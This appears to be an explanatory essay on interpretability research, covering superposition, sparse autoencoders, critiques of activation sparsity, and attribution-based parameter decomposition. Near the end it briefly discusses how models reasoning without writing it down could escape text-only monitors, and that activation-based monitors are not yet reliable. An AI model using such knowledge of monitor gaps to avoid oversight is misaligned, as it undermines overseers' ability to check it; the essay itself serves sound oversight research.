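# Parameter decomposition and the sparsity assumption in interpretability

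## Weights, activations and the kinds of sparsity

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Engineers design the training, but the network learns its own procedure, and nobody can yet write down the procedure that a large language model follows. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) splits the job of recovering this procedure into three steps: break the network into parts, describe what each part does, then test the descriptions. How to break up the network remains a central problem. The most popular methods break up its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. Parameter decomposition, a newer family of methods that dates from January 2025, breaks up its weights, the numbers set by training. Both approaches assume sparsity, which roughly means that only a few things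 out of many matter at any one time. Researchers use the word for several different properties, though, and evidence for one is easy to mistake for evidence for another.

### A network with eight weights

Take a network with two inputs, two neurons in the middle and two outputs. Its weights form two matrices:

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

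When the network's input is (3, 1), multiplying by $W_1$ gives 3 + 1 = 4 for the first neuron and 3 − 1 = 2 for the second. Each neuron then applies a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Both numbers are positive, so the neurons' activations are 4 and 2. Multiplying these by $W_2$ gives the output scores 2 and 2. A language model has one such score for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, and a final softmax step converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. Here the scores are equal, so softmax gives each output a probability of one half.

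With the input (1, 3), the first neuron again receives 4, but the second receives −2, which its ReLU sets to zero. The scores are now 2 and 0, and the probabilities are about 0.88 and 0.12.

The activations changed between the two runs, but the weights stayed the same. An activation is the result of a computation on one input, while a weight matrix, together with the ReLUs, helps carry out the computation on every input. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, and it is their main reason for preferring to decompose weights.

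The weights in the two matrices can also be written in a row as a single vector, (1, 1, 1, −1, 0.5, 0, 0, 1), which is a point in an eight-dimensional "parameter space". Any network can be described this way, so a language model with 67 million parameters, which is small by current standards, is one point in a space of 67 million dimensions. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) adopt this view in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* because a single piece of knowledge, such as the fact that the sky is blue, may involve neurons in several layers. A vector in parameter space can have nonzero entries in all of those layers, so it can represent all of that knowledge.

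### Neurons, features and superposition

Neurons are the obvious parts of a network, and some are easy to understand. Image models contain neurons that respond to curves or to dogs' snouts, but such neurons are rare in language models. The post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* reports that GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and that these captured more than half of the variance in a neuron's activity for only 5,203 of them, or under 2%. Some of that shortfall may be due to GPT-4, since language models sometimes miss patterns that depend on the next or the previous token, as Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. But many neurons do respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic.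 Attention heads, which move information between tokens, are often polysemantic too, and Sharkey and colleagues cite work suggesting that some representations span several layers.

A neuron can be polysemantic simply because the network stores its inputs along directions that don't line up with the neurons. Before the ReLU, the small network above stores its first input along the direction (1, 1) and its second along (1, −1). Each neuron responds to both inputs, but the two directions are at right angles, so measuring along them recovers both inputs exactly. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that superposition should be defined in terms of directions.

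Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input, such as "this text is in French". The network stores each feature as a direction, and the distance along that direction is the feature's strength. A space of 500 dimensions can hold only 500 directions at right angles to one another, so any further direction overlaps with some of the others. Reading off one feature then also picks up a little of the features it overlaps with, an effect usually called interference.

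*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that networks sometimes store more features than they have dimensions, even though the features then interfere with each other. The researchers trained tiny networks to compress a list of made-up features into a narrow layer and then reconstruct the list. Given five features and two dimensions, with every feature present on every input, the network kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. When the researchers made the features sparse, so that each was absent from most inputs, the networks began to store more than two, at first in pairs that point in opposite directions.

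Shi and colleagues show why sparsity matters using the smallest possible case, two features stored in a single number. Each feature is independently on (1) with probability $p$ and off (0) otherwise, and the stored number is $h = f_1 - f_2$. ReLU($h$) reads the first feature and ReLU($-h$) reads the second. Both readings are exactly right unless both features are on, which happens with probability $p^2$. In that case $h$ is zero and both features are read as off. At $p = 0.01$ the scheme fails once in 10,000 inputs, and the readout explains about 99% of the variance of each feature. At $p = 0.5$ it explains none, and storing only the first feature would work at least as well. The ReLU is also essential, because the best linear readout explains half of the variance at any $p$.

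The condition is still needed with more dimensions. Three features can share a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart, and a ReLU readout then recovers any one of them perfectly when it occurs alone. When all three occur with equal strength, their vectors sum to zero, so the result is the same as for an empty input.

The rule that few features may be present at once holds for features that occur independently, but real features do not occur independently. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained similar networks to reconstruct which of 10,000 common words appear in passages of Wikipedia text, and found that overlap between related words can help. For example, the presence of "December" helps the network reconstruct "Christmas" correctly. This arrangement appeared mainly when the narrow layer was especially small or when training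 penalised large weights.

Elhage and colleagues warned in 2022 that it was very unclear how far their toy results on superposition applied to full-sized models. There is now better evidence that full-sized models use superposition. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) analysed four families of open language models and found strong superposition in all of them, in quantitative agreement with a toy model whose error is inversely proportional to the number of dimensions. This doesn't show which features the models store.

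### Sparse dictionary learning

If activations are sums of a few feature directions, it should be possible to work backwards from many recorded activations to the directions. Sparse dictionary learning attempts this. Its best-known form, the sparse autoencoder, is a small extra network that takes an activation vector $h$, computes a long list of coefficients $c_i$, most of them zero, and rebuilds the vector as $\hat h = \sum_i c_i d_i$, where the $d_i$ are learned directions (the "dictionary"). Cunningham and colleagues train it to minimise

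$$\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |c_i|$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, which every active coefficient increases, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. All the directions must have length one. Otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the coefficients and stretching the directions to compensate, without making the coefficients any sparser. The dictionary holds more directions than the activation has dimensions, because otherwise it could not reveal superposition. The researcher chooses how many more.

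*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses an objective with the same two terms, though other designs now fix the number of active coefficients directly. That number, counted on one input or token, is called L0. A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict a layer's output from the layer's input, so it imitates a step of the computation.

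Cunningham and colleagues found directions that were easier to describe than neurons. One responded almost only to apostrophes, and removing it worsened the model's prediction of a following "s", as in "let's", more than any other prediction. However, the method still describes activations, and relating that description to the weights takes further work.

### Cutting up a weight matrix

To break up weights, one needs pieces smaller than a whole matrix. The simplest is a rank-one matrix, a column of numbers $u$ multiplied by a row of numbers $v^\top$. Applied to an activation vector $x$ it gives

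$$(u v^\top)\,x = (v \cdot x)\,u$$

Here $v$ is the read direction, and $v \cdot x$ measures how much of $x$ lies along it. The output is the write direction $u$ multiplied by that amount. Any part of $x$ at right angles to $v$ has no effect on the output.

Every matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices, and usually in endlessly many ways. The matrix $W_1$ from the small network splits by rows or by columns:

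$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

Both sums are exact. On the input (2, 2), the split by rows needs only one of its pieces, because the piece that reads along (1, −1) gives 2 − 2 = 0, while the split by columns needs both. On the input (5, 0), the split by columns needs only one piece and the split by rows needs both. The matrix alone gives no reason to prefer either split. If we prefer the split that uses fewer pieces per input, the choice depends on which inputs the network receives.

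To test whether a piece of a network is needed, researchers remove it, run the network again and compare the results, a method called ablation. Ablating an activation requires choosing a value to replace it. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, for example, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) freeze a neuron at its average activation over the training data. Ablating a piece of a weight matrix requires no such choice, because multiplying the piece by zero, or by 0.5 for a partial ablation, leaves an ordinary set of weights for the same network.

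The comparison needs a measure of how far the output has moved. For probabilities the standard choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the original network gives output $i$ the probability $P_i$ and the ablated one gives it $Q_i$, then

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i P_i \log \frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they become more different. It also depends on the order of $P$ and $Q$. In the small network with the input (3, 1), removing the piece of $W_1$ that feeds the second neuron shifts the probabilities from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.88 and 0.12, a KL divergence of 0.43. Removing half of the piece gives a divergence of 0.12. With the input (1, 3), removing the whole piece gives a divergence of zero, because the ReLU had already set that neuron's output to zero.

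### Three properties with one name

Sparse dictionary learning assumes activation sparsity, meaning that each activation vector is a weighted sum of a few directions drawn from a large set. For example, the activation at the apostrophe in "let's" would combine the apostrophe direction with a few others, and all remaining directions would have coefficients of zero.

Sparse use is the assumption that a network needs only a few of its mechanisms, the working parts of its computation, to produce its output on any one input. For example, Braun and colleagues expect that one could delete the weights that hold the fact about the colour of the sky without changing the output on a text about something else. In the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, each token position used 205 of about 10,000 pieces on average.

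Weight sparsity means that most individual weights are exactly zero. Ordinary networks don't have this property, so Gao and colleagues trained language models to have it. In their sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron connects to just a few others. A network can use its weights sparsely without weight sparsity. Mixture-of-experts models, for example, are designed to run only some of their sub-networks on each input, but almost all their weights are nonzero.

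When Gao and colleagues made weights sparser, the activations became sparser too. But a mechanism can be rarely used even when the activations it reads are dense. Bushnaq and colleagues name two ways in which weights go unused on an input: the activations may be orthogonal to the read direction, or they may fail to trigger a ReLU. The second requires no particular structure in the activations. Suppose the activations entering a layer follow a Gaussian distribution that is the same in every direction. Every coordinate is then nonzero on practically every input, and no set of feature directions stands out. A neuron that reads along one direction and subtracts three standard deviations before its ReLU fires on about one input in 740. On all the others, one could scale its read weights down, even to zero, without changing anything downstream.

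A weight component can be inactive because the activations are at right angles to the direction it reads, but this happens only if the activations leave some directions empty on a given input. Sparse activations also don't guarantee sparse computation, since an activation made of a single direction activates every neuron in the next layer if all of them read that direction.

Neural networks are not guaranteed to be sparse in any of these ways. Gao and colleagues get weight sparsity by imposing it. On activation sparsity, Sharkey and colleagues leave open whether the superposition hypothesis is true of networks or only useful to researchers. Bushnaq and colleagues "take for granted" that a typical network does not use all its mechanisms on every input. They cite earlier work in which networks appear to leave parameters unused, but their main reason is that a network without this property would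 have no separate parts to find. That reason explains why a researcher would want sparse use to hold, but does not show that it does. This leaves open what justifies either assumption about a network that was not trained to be sparse.

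## Doubts about activation sparsity, and its defence

The case for activation sparsity starts from the fact that endlessly many sets of directions can represent a layer's activations equally well as weighted sums, because one can rotate any set and adjust the coefficients to match. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, explains how sparsity can select one set. Suppose a layer has two dimensions and every activation lies on one of two axes. The activation (3, 0) then needs a single coefficient, 3. If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, it needs two coefficients of about 2.1 each, and the sum of their absolute values, which a sparse autoencoder penalises, rises from 3 to about 4.2. The penalty therefore favours the original axes. If the activations were equally common in every direction, turning the axes would not change the average penalty, so sparsity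 would give no reason to prefer one set of axes over another.

In sparse recovery theory, a penalised reconstruction can identify which directions are active if $k\mu$ is small enough, where $k$ is the number of directions active at once and $\mu$ is the most that any two directions overlap. But this result assumes that the researcher already has the right dictionary of directions and that the data are sparse sums of its entries. Interpretability researchers have to learn the dictionary from the activations, and whether the activations are sparse sums is in dispute.

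### Features of the activations or features of the model

In January 2025, *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, by researchers at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, questioned the whole practice of decomposing activations one layer at a time. It distinguishes features of the activations, which are directions that describe the statistical patterns in a layer's activations as briefly as possible, from features of the model, which are the directions that the network's own computations use. One could find features of the model by drawing every feature as a point, linking it to the features it helps to compute, and looking for the set of features that gives the simplest graph of the whole network. A sparse autoencoder works from one layer's activations, without that graph, so the researchers expect it to find features of the activations, and they give four examples.

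1. *Unused patterns in the data.* A network computes some function of two inputs, $x$ and $y$. In the data, $x$ and $y$ always fall on a complicated curve, but the network makes no use of this and handles them as if they were unrelated. The curve still shows up in the activations, where a researcher could take it for part of the network's method. Real text is full of such regularities, and a network of limited size can use only some of them.

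2. *The wrong sparse dictionary.* Imagine activations that lie along a curve in ten dimensions. A sparse autoencoder with 500 features can cover the curve with short segments, only a few of them active at a time. The later layers, however, may read the curve through 100 directions, closely spaced where precision matters and widely spaced elsewhere. Both descriptions are sparse, and nothing in the activations favours the 100 over the 500. The researchers did find a set of segment-like features in GPT-2, at the input to its first layer, where the curve encodes each token's position in the text.

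3. *Merged features.* A layer represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and later layers read colour and shape separately. A dictionary with four entries could hold blue, red, square and circle, or it could hold the four combinations. Say that the colour and shape directions have length one and are at right angles. Describing a blue square with "blue" and "square" then takes two active features with coefficients that add up to 2. A single "blue square" direction of length one does it with one coefficient of about 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, so the penalty decides, and it favours the combinations however weak it is.

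4. *By-products of computation.* A layer of ten neurons approximates $x^2$. The next weights read only one direction in the ten-dimensional space, the one that gives $x^2$, and the other nine dimensions are by-products. Without those weights, nothing marks the useful direction. The researchers then scale this up to 40,000 neurons that compute 80,000 functions with ten neurons each, so that an average neuron serves 20 functions. An autoencoder would break each function's ten-dimensional space into directions that look roughly meaningful, because they all relate to the same subtask, but that almost certainly don't include the one that matters.

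In the discussion under *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a reader objected to the third example, arguing that one should be able to tell from the activations alone that the space factors into colour and shape. The researchers agreed that this is possible in principle, but asked how one would know that the factored description is the right one. The activations would factor in the same way whether the later layers read colour and shape separately or responded only to blue squares.

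The same reader called the arguments suggestive but not conclusive, and the researchers accepted this. All four examples are constructed, so they show that activation methods can go wrong but not how often. One result from real models raises a similar doubt. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports a preliminary finding that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer the model's behaviour. If so, the activations that a feature describes aren't enough to determine how much the feature matters.

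### Dictionaries that disagree

If a network has one true set of features, dictionaries of different sizes should converge on it. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit breaks into smaller ones. They trained eight sparse autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and also used two for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google.

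To test completeness, they moved features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, which they call stitching. They compared the features' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Features unlike any in the smaller dictionary (cosine similarity below 0.7 for GPT-2) tended to improve its reconstructions, so the smaller dictionary had missed something. Features with a close match tended to make the reconstructions worse, because the dictionary then counted the same information twice. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest GPT-2 dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure". On text where it was active, the smallest dictionary's average error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, about twice as much as the larger dictionary's error rose. The error also fell with every doubling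 of dictionary size, reaching 1.14 for the largest, which suggests that even the largest dictionary was incomplete.

Leask and colleagues tested whether features are atomic by training a second sparse autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 features. This "meta" dictionary had 2,304 entries and used about four of them to represent each original direction. The entries for the Albert Einstein direction included science, famous people and Germany. Given descriptions of the entries, GPT-4o-mini picked the right original feature from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The entries also resembled the features of a small dictionary trained directly on the activations, so large dictionaries seem to contain many combinations of features that smaller ones list separately.

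This is good evidence against a canonical dictionary, but weaker evidence about the network itself. The meta dictionary left about 45% of the variance unexplained. A network may also give related features overlapping directions, as Prieto and colleagues found with "December" and "Christmas", without building one from the other.

Changing only the random seed, which sets an autoencoder's starting weights, also changes the features it learns. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model, using the same data in the same order. They paired features across the two autoencoders to make the pairs as similar as possible, once by read direction and once by write direction. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings,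 with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both. Only 42% were shared. For Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of about 131,000 features, 30% were shared. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of an average dictionary's features appeared in none of the other eight.

Some of the unshared features were easy to describe. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the closest feature in the other dictionary was unrelated. A single dictionary therefore misses some interpretable features by chance. Autoencoders with the older penalty on the sum of the coefficients agreed more across seeds than those that keep a fixed number of features active. Earlier work on GPT-2, using smaller dictionaries of the older type, had found more than 90% agreement. Larger dictionaries agreed less, so scaling up doesn't seem to solve the problem.

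The most detailed follow-up, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), gives the defenders some support. The researchers trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, and most features reappeared either nearly always or almost never. Removing unstable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even though the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to allow for their being less active. Unstable features also tended to respond to surface patterns. Their descriptions mentioned substrings 39% of the time, against 11% for stable features.

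The unstable features rarely recurred individually, but together they covered much the same region of activation space in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues infer that the runs often found the same region but with different axes, which is the rotation problem that sparsity should have solved. They reproduced the effect in synthetic data with known true features, where the autoencoders recovered the right subspace but not the individual features in it.

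Even if all 96 dictionaries contained a "blue square" feature, that would not prove that the feature belongs to the network. But the differences between runs show that the objective does not uniquely determine a sizeable minority of features.

### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting is the best-known way dictionary size changes the result. Leask and colleagues recount a case in which a small dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, and a larger one had three, for letters, for digits and for encoded ordinary text. Both dictionaries can be right, just as a map of a country's regions and a map of its towns can both be right. But the number of features partly depends on the dictionary size the researcher chose. The developers of parameter decomposition claim that their method avoids this problem.

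Absorption does more harm. A dictionary may have a general feature for words that start with L and a specific one for the token "lion". Paulo and Belrose describe how the specific feature can stop the general one from being active on "lion", although both apply. As with the blue square, a "lion" direction that includes "starts with L" saves one active feature. A researcher who inspects the general feature then finds a sensible rule with unexplained exceptions. Anyone who used such a feature to detect, say, deceptive text would miss the cases that a narrower feature had absorbed. Paulo and Belrose found no absorption in their own autoencoders, though the available test was not designed for the kind of layer they used.

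### The strong feature hypothesis

Some doubts would remain even if every dictionary contained the same features. Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, raised several in a 2024 essay, *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*. Smith distinguishes the weak claim that networks represent some features as directions from the strong claim that everything in a network's computation works through such directions. Smith considers the weak claim well supported. Researchers often add the assumption that each direction has a single meaning that a person can understand. If all of this held, a long enough list of features would completely describe a network, and one could check its safety by going through the list.

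Smith doubts both that features have single meanings and that they are complete. "Dog" could be one concept or a family of breeds, and there is no reason to expect a network to use one rather than the other. Some useful variables also have no meaning outside the computation. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but the counter corresponds to nothing in the input or output, so looking at the texts that activate it would reveal little.

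The argument against completeness borrows from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that a system can know something without storing it as an explicit statement. Smith's example is DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero. When it prefers the better of two moves after a deep search, the reasons may not be stored anywhere inside it, because the preference comes from the search as a whole. Smith suggests that circuits may be primary, and features a by-product of some of them. In a later review of the essay, Smith thought it should have been more confident and called the hypothesis wrong outright. On this view, existing methods still find real and interesting directions, but a list of those directions can't show that something is absent from the model.

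In a newer challenge, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition and that neurons are mostly understandable as they are. Cammarata blames the confusing neurons of an early image model on ordinary design problems. In the last layer of models with better designs, 99–100% of neurons are easy to interpret. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, by the LessWrong user testingthewaters (2026), reports that Goodfire also found that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a mixture-of-experts model raises its loss by only 2.9%. Results like these support a form of sparsity but weaken the case for a learned dictionary. They are hard to reconcile with the GPT-2 neurons that GPT-4 mostly failed to explain. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

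### Is sparsity a good proxy for interpretability?

Researchers want sparse features partly because they expect them to be easier to understand. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) defines the usual score for how understandable a feature is. A language model writes a description of the feature from examples and then predicts which new sequences activate it, and the score is the share of correct predictions.

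On this kind of measure, sparser is usually better, within limits. In *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025), standard autoencoders with 128 active features tended to be less interpretable than those with 32, but a single autoencoder trained to work at every level up to 128 scored almost the same at both. *CE-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, reports a negative correlation between interpretability and "sparsity". The term appears to mean the number of active features, since the benchmark's score penalises higher values, so this result also favours sparser autoencoders.

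*SplInterp* (2025) cites a study in which sparse autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights got scores very similar to those for trained transformers. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a high score doesn't show that the network learned the feature. A describable feature can come from the input text and the autoencoder alone. This sort of result is expected if, as Apollo Research worries, autoencoders pick up patterns in the data that the network doesn't use.

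Sparsity also reduces accuracy. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that replacing one layer's activations with the reconstruction from a leading autoencoder of the time usually reduced a language model's performance to about that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, agreed in reply that the loss was real, but said that it is hard to convert into computing power well, and guessed that autoencoders could be useful anyway.

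### The case for staying with activations

One defence is that a description in the wrong units can still be true. A commenter on the Apollo post argued that a dictionary with "red square" and "red circle" contains the same information as one with "red", because one can add up the effects of the two combinations on later layers. The researchers replied that this argument also applies to raw neurons, which describe the activations with no error. Finding the right units is the purpose of a decomposition. The commenter granted the point about neurons but saw a large practical difference, since people can understand "red square" but not a list of neuron activations. The two sides disagree about the goal, since merged features are adequate for learning which concepts a model represents but not for learning how it computes with them.

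Another commenter defended activations on grounds of safety. Someone who knows every weight of a classifier that separates A from B still can't tell whether it is safe without knowing what A and B are. The same weights could be harmless on one set of inputs and dangerous on another. This is a strong argument against reading weights in isolation, but a weaker one against methods that decompose weights by running the network on data, since the data can show what A and B are.

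The most influential defence involves giving up the search for true parts. Nanda, Smith and six colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that their team had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to working directly on safety problems and measuring progress by experiment. Anthropic's interpretability team followed a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team once sought a full account of a model's mechanisms but now mostly does work that should help safety within 6 to 18 months. A main reason is that models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so monitors that read only its text could miss more. The alternative is to inspect the activations directly. Anthropic already runs monitors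 built partly on tools that translate activations into text, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

This is a good reason to keep studying activations, but it doesn't support activation sparsity. We can monitor activations without assuming that they are sums of a few directions, and train a classifier to detect one kind of behaviour without a dictionary.

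### What a move to weights could change

The unused curve, the mismatch between 500 features and 100 directions, and the hidden $x^2$ direction all arise when a researcher studies a layer's activations without the weights the network applies to them. Decomposing the weights restores that information. Transcoders and autoencoders trained on a whole network's output also use some of it, so they are another remedy, although the Apollo researchers doubt that these tools solve every case. Smith's suggestion that circuits come before features is another reason to study the weights, provided that the circuits can be divided into parts.

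Splitting, absorption and unstable features have a different cause. The objective rewards descriptions with few active parts, and several descriptions, some of them misleading, can earn nearly the same reward. A method that looks for few active pieces of weight applies the same kind of pressure to weights instead of activations. The coloured shapes example involves both kinds of problem. The later weights show that the network reads colour and shape separately, but a method that rewards fewer active pieces could still merge them unless another requirement prevents it.

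## Attribution-based parameter decomposition

In January 2025, researchers at Apollo Research published attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), a method for decomposing a network's weights. APD writes the network's parameter vector as a sum of components and trains them so that the network needs only a few on any input. The researchers applied it only to toy networks, and newer methods have replaced it. But those methods keep most of APD's criteria, and much of their design is meant to address its faults.

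### Why look in the weights

Gradient descent, the usual way of training a network, changes all the weights a little at a time in the direction that reduces the network's errors. Everything the network learns therefore ends up in its parameter vector, and Braun and colleagues conclude that it is natural to look for mechanisms as vectors in the same space. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) similarly argues that if gradient descent writes mechanisms directly into the weights, we should look for them there.

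A network's weights contain whatever it has learned, but it is a further assumption that they contain it as separate vectors that add up to the full weights. The argument for decomposing parameters also supports more than one method. Local loss landscape decomposition, which another team proposed soon after attribution-based parameter decomposition, looks for rarely used directions in parameter space too, but it reconstructs gradients instead of weights.

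Braun and colleagues also list four things that a space of mechanisms should allow. First, it should range from doing nothing to doing everything the network does. Parameter space meets this requirement because the zero vector does nothing and the network's own parameter vector does everything. A single mechanism would lie in between, which they take to mean a shorter vector that points partly in the same direction as the network's. Second, mechanisms should be free to spread over several neurons, attention heads or layers. Third, there should be room for more mechanisms than neurons, since networks seem able to compute in superposition. Fourth, a mechanism may have to work on several dimensions at once. The usual example is the days of the week, which lie around a circle in activation space and are described more briefly by one two-dimensional object than by seven separate directions.

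Parameter space meets all four requirements, but so would a poor choice of vectors within it. Selecting the right vectors takes further criteria.

### Three criteria

A neuron-by-neuron description of a network is accurate but needlessly long, and many of its parts are polysemantic. Braun and colleagues therefore ask for three properties:

- *Parameter faithfulness* (their word is just "faithfulness"): the components sum to the network's weights.
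- *Minimality*: the network needs as few components as possible to reproduce its output on any one input.
- *Simplicity*: each component involves as little computational machinery as possible. In practice this means few layers and a low rank, where the rank of a matrix is the smallest number of rank-one matrices that add up to it.

Faithfulness, minimality and simplicity are all needed, because dropping any one of them would allow a useless decomposition. A single component equal to the whole network is faithful and minimal, but it leaves the network undecomposed. Treating every individual weight as a component is faithful and simple, but the network then needs a huge number of components on each input. Without parameter faithfulness, the components could reproduce the network's outputs with quite different weights, and would then explain a different network that behaves the same way.

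Braun and colleagues describe a remaining loophole. The components could be a set of small expert networks, each able to do one of the target network's tasks but otherwise unrelated to it, plus one last component equal to the target's weights minus the sum of the experts. These components sum to the target exactly, and one expert is enough on any input, yet the experts reveal nothing about how the target works. To close the loophole, Braun and colleagues require that one can ablate the inactive components partly, and in any combination, without changing the output. The experts would fail this test, since leaving in half of the last component would ruin the output. But checking every combination is impossible in practice, and APD's training never tries more than one per input. Later methods build the requirement, now called mechanistic faithfulness, into training.

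### Counting bits

The minimum description length principle motivates minimality and simplicity. Under this principle, the best account of some data is the shortest complete one. Braun and colleagues apply it to a record of which components affected the output on each input, and by how much.

Suppose there are $C$ components, all of rank one, and that recording the effect of one takes $\alpha$ bits. A full list takes $C\alpha$ bits per input. If only a few components matter, it is cheaper to name those and leave out the rest, at a cost of $\log_2 C$ bits for each name. With 1,024 components and 8 bits per effect, the full list takes 8,192 bits, while naming five active components and giving their effects takes 5 × (10 + 8) = 90. A component of higher rank needs one number per rank but only one name, so the cost for an input $x$ becomes

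$$L(x) = \sum_{c\ \text{active on}\ x} \big(\log_2 C + \alpha \cdot \text{rank}(P_c)\big)$$

where $P_c$ is component number $c$ and its rank is the total over all of its matrices. The first term counts the active components, which gives minimality. The second counts their ranks, which gives simplicity.

The formula also determines when two pieces should form one component. In the example, two rank-one pieces take 18 bits each as separate components. Merged, they take 10 + 16 = 26 bits whenever the network uses either. If the network always uses both at once, merging saves 10 bits. If it uses both on fewer than 44% of the inputs where it uses either, keeping them apart takes fewer bits. In general, the threshold is $\alpha/(\alpha + \log_2 C)$. With $\alpha = 90$ it rises to 90%, and as $\alpha$ grows without limit, every component ends up with rank one. With $\alpha = 0$, everything merges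 back into the original network.

So the principle does not determine a decomposition until the researcher chooses $\alpha$, which plays part of the role that dictionary size plays in a sparse autoencoder. In *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, the podcaster Daniel Filan told Sharkey, one of APD's designers, that he had expected description length to settle such choices. Sharkey replied that one has to hold some quantities fixed, such as the error, and minimise the others. He thought the best one could hope for might be a good trade-off curve, with no single optimum on it.

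The result also depends on the inputs. Filan imagined decomposing a car whose steering wheel and speedometer are both in use on every drive. APD's criteria would then give no reason to separate them, although a mechanic who tested the speedometer alone would see that they are different parts. Sharkey agreed that the method needs inputs varied enough to distinguish mechanisms. Small networks that have learned modular arithmetic are a harder case, since they may use all of their mechanisms on every input. For these, APD might return the original network, which Sharkey was willing to accept.

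### What a feature would be

If mechanisms are the basic parts, they can be used to define features, a term that interpretability researchers have struggled to pin down. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions in 2022. If a feature is any function of the input, then "cat or car" is as good a feature as "cat". Defining a feature as a property that people can understand leaves out concepts they have yet to grasp, such as a chemical structure that a protein-folding model might have discovered. They tentatively used the third definition, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Braun and colleagues object that this defines the contents of one network by reference to another, and that it may not cover multidimensional features.

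"Interpretability in Parameter Space" proposes that a feature is a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. "Cat" is then a feature of a network that has a mechanism for cats, and "cat or car" is a feature only if the network has a mechanism dedicated to that combination. A property can be a feature even if nobody understands it. Some mechanisms would have no natural feature, because they are steps of the algorithm that run on every input.

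This definition of a feature depends on the decomposition, so if two decompositions of a network score equally well, the network has two sets of features. Sharkey told Filan that he was still unsure whether natural networks have a true decomposition or only a best description, meaning the shortest and simplest one.

One of two further benefits that Braun and colleagues expect is an explanation of feature geometry, such as why an autoencoder's Albert Einstein direction resembles its directions for physics. They argue that the network applies physics-related mechanisms to whatever lies along the Einstein direction, so these mechanisms should account for the geometry. Sharkey conceded that components might have an unexplained geometry of their own.

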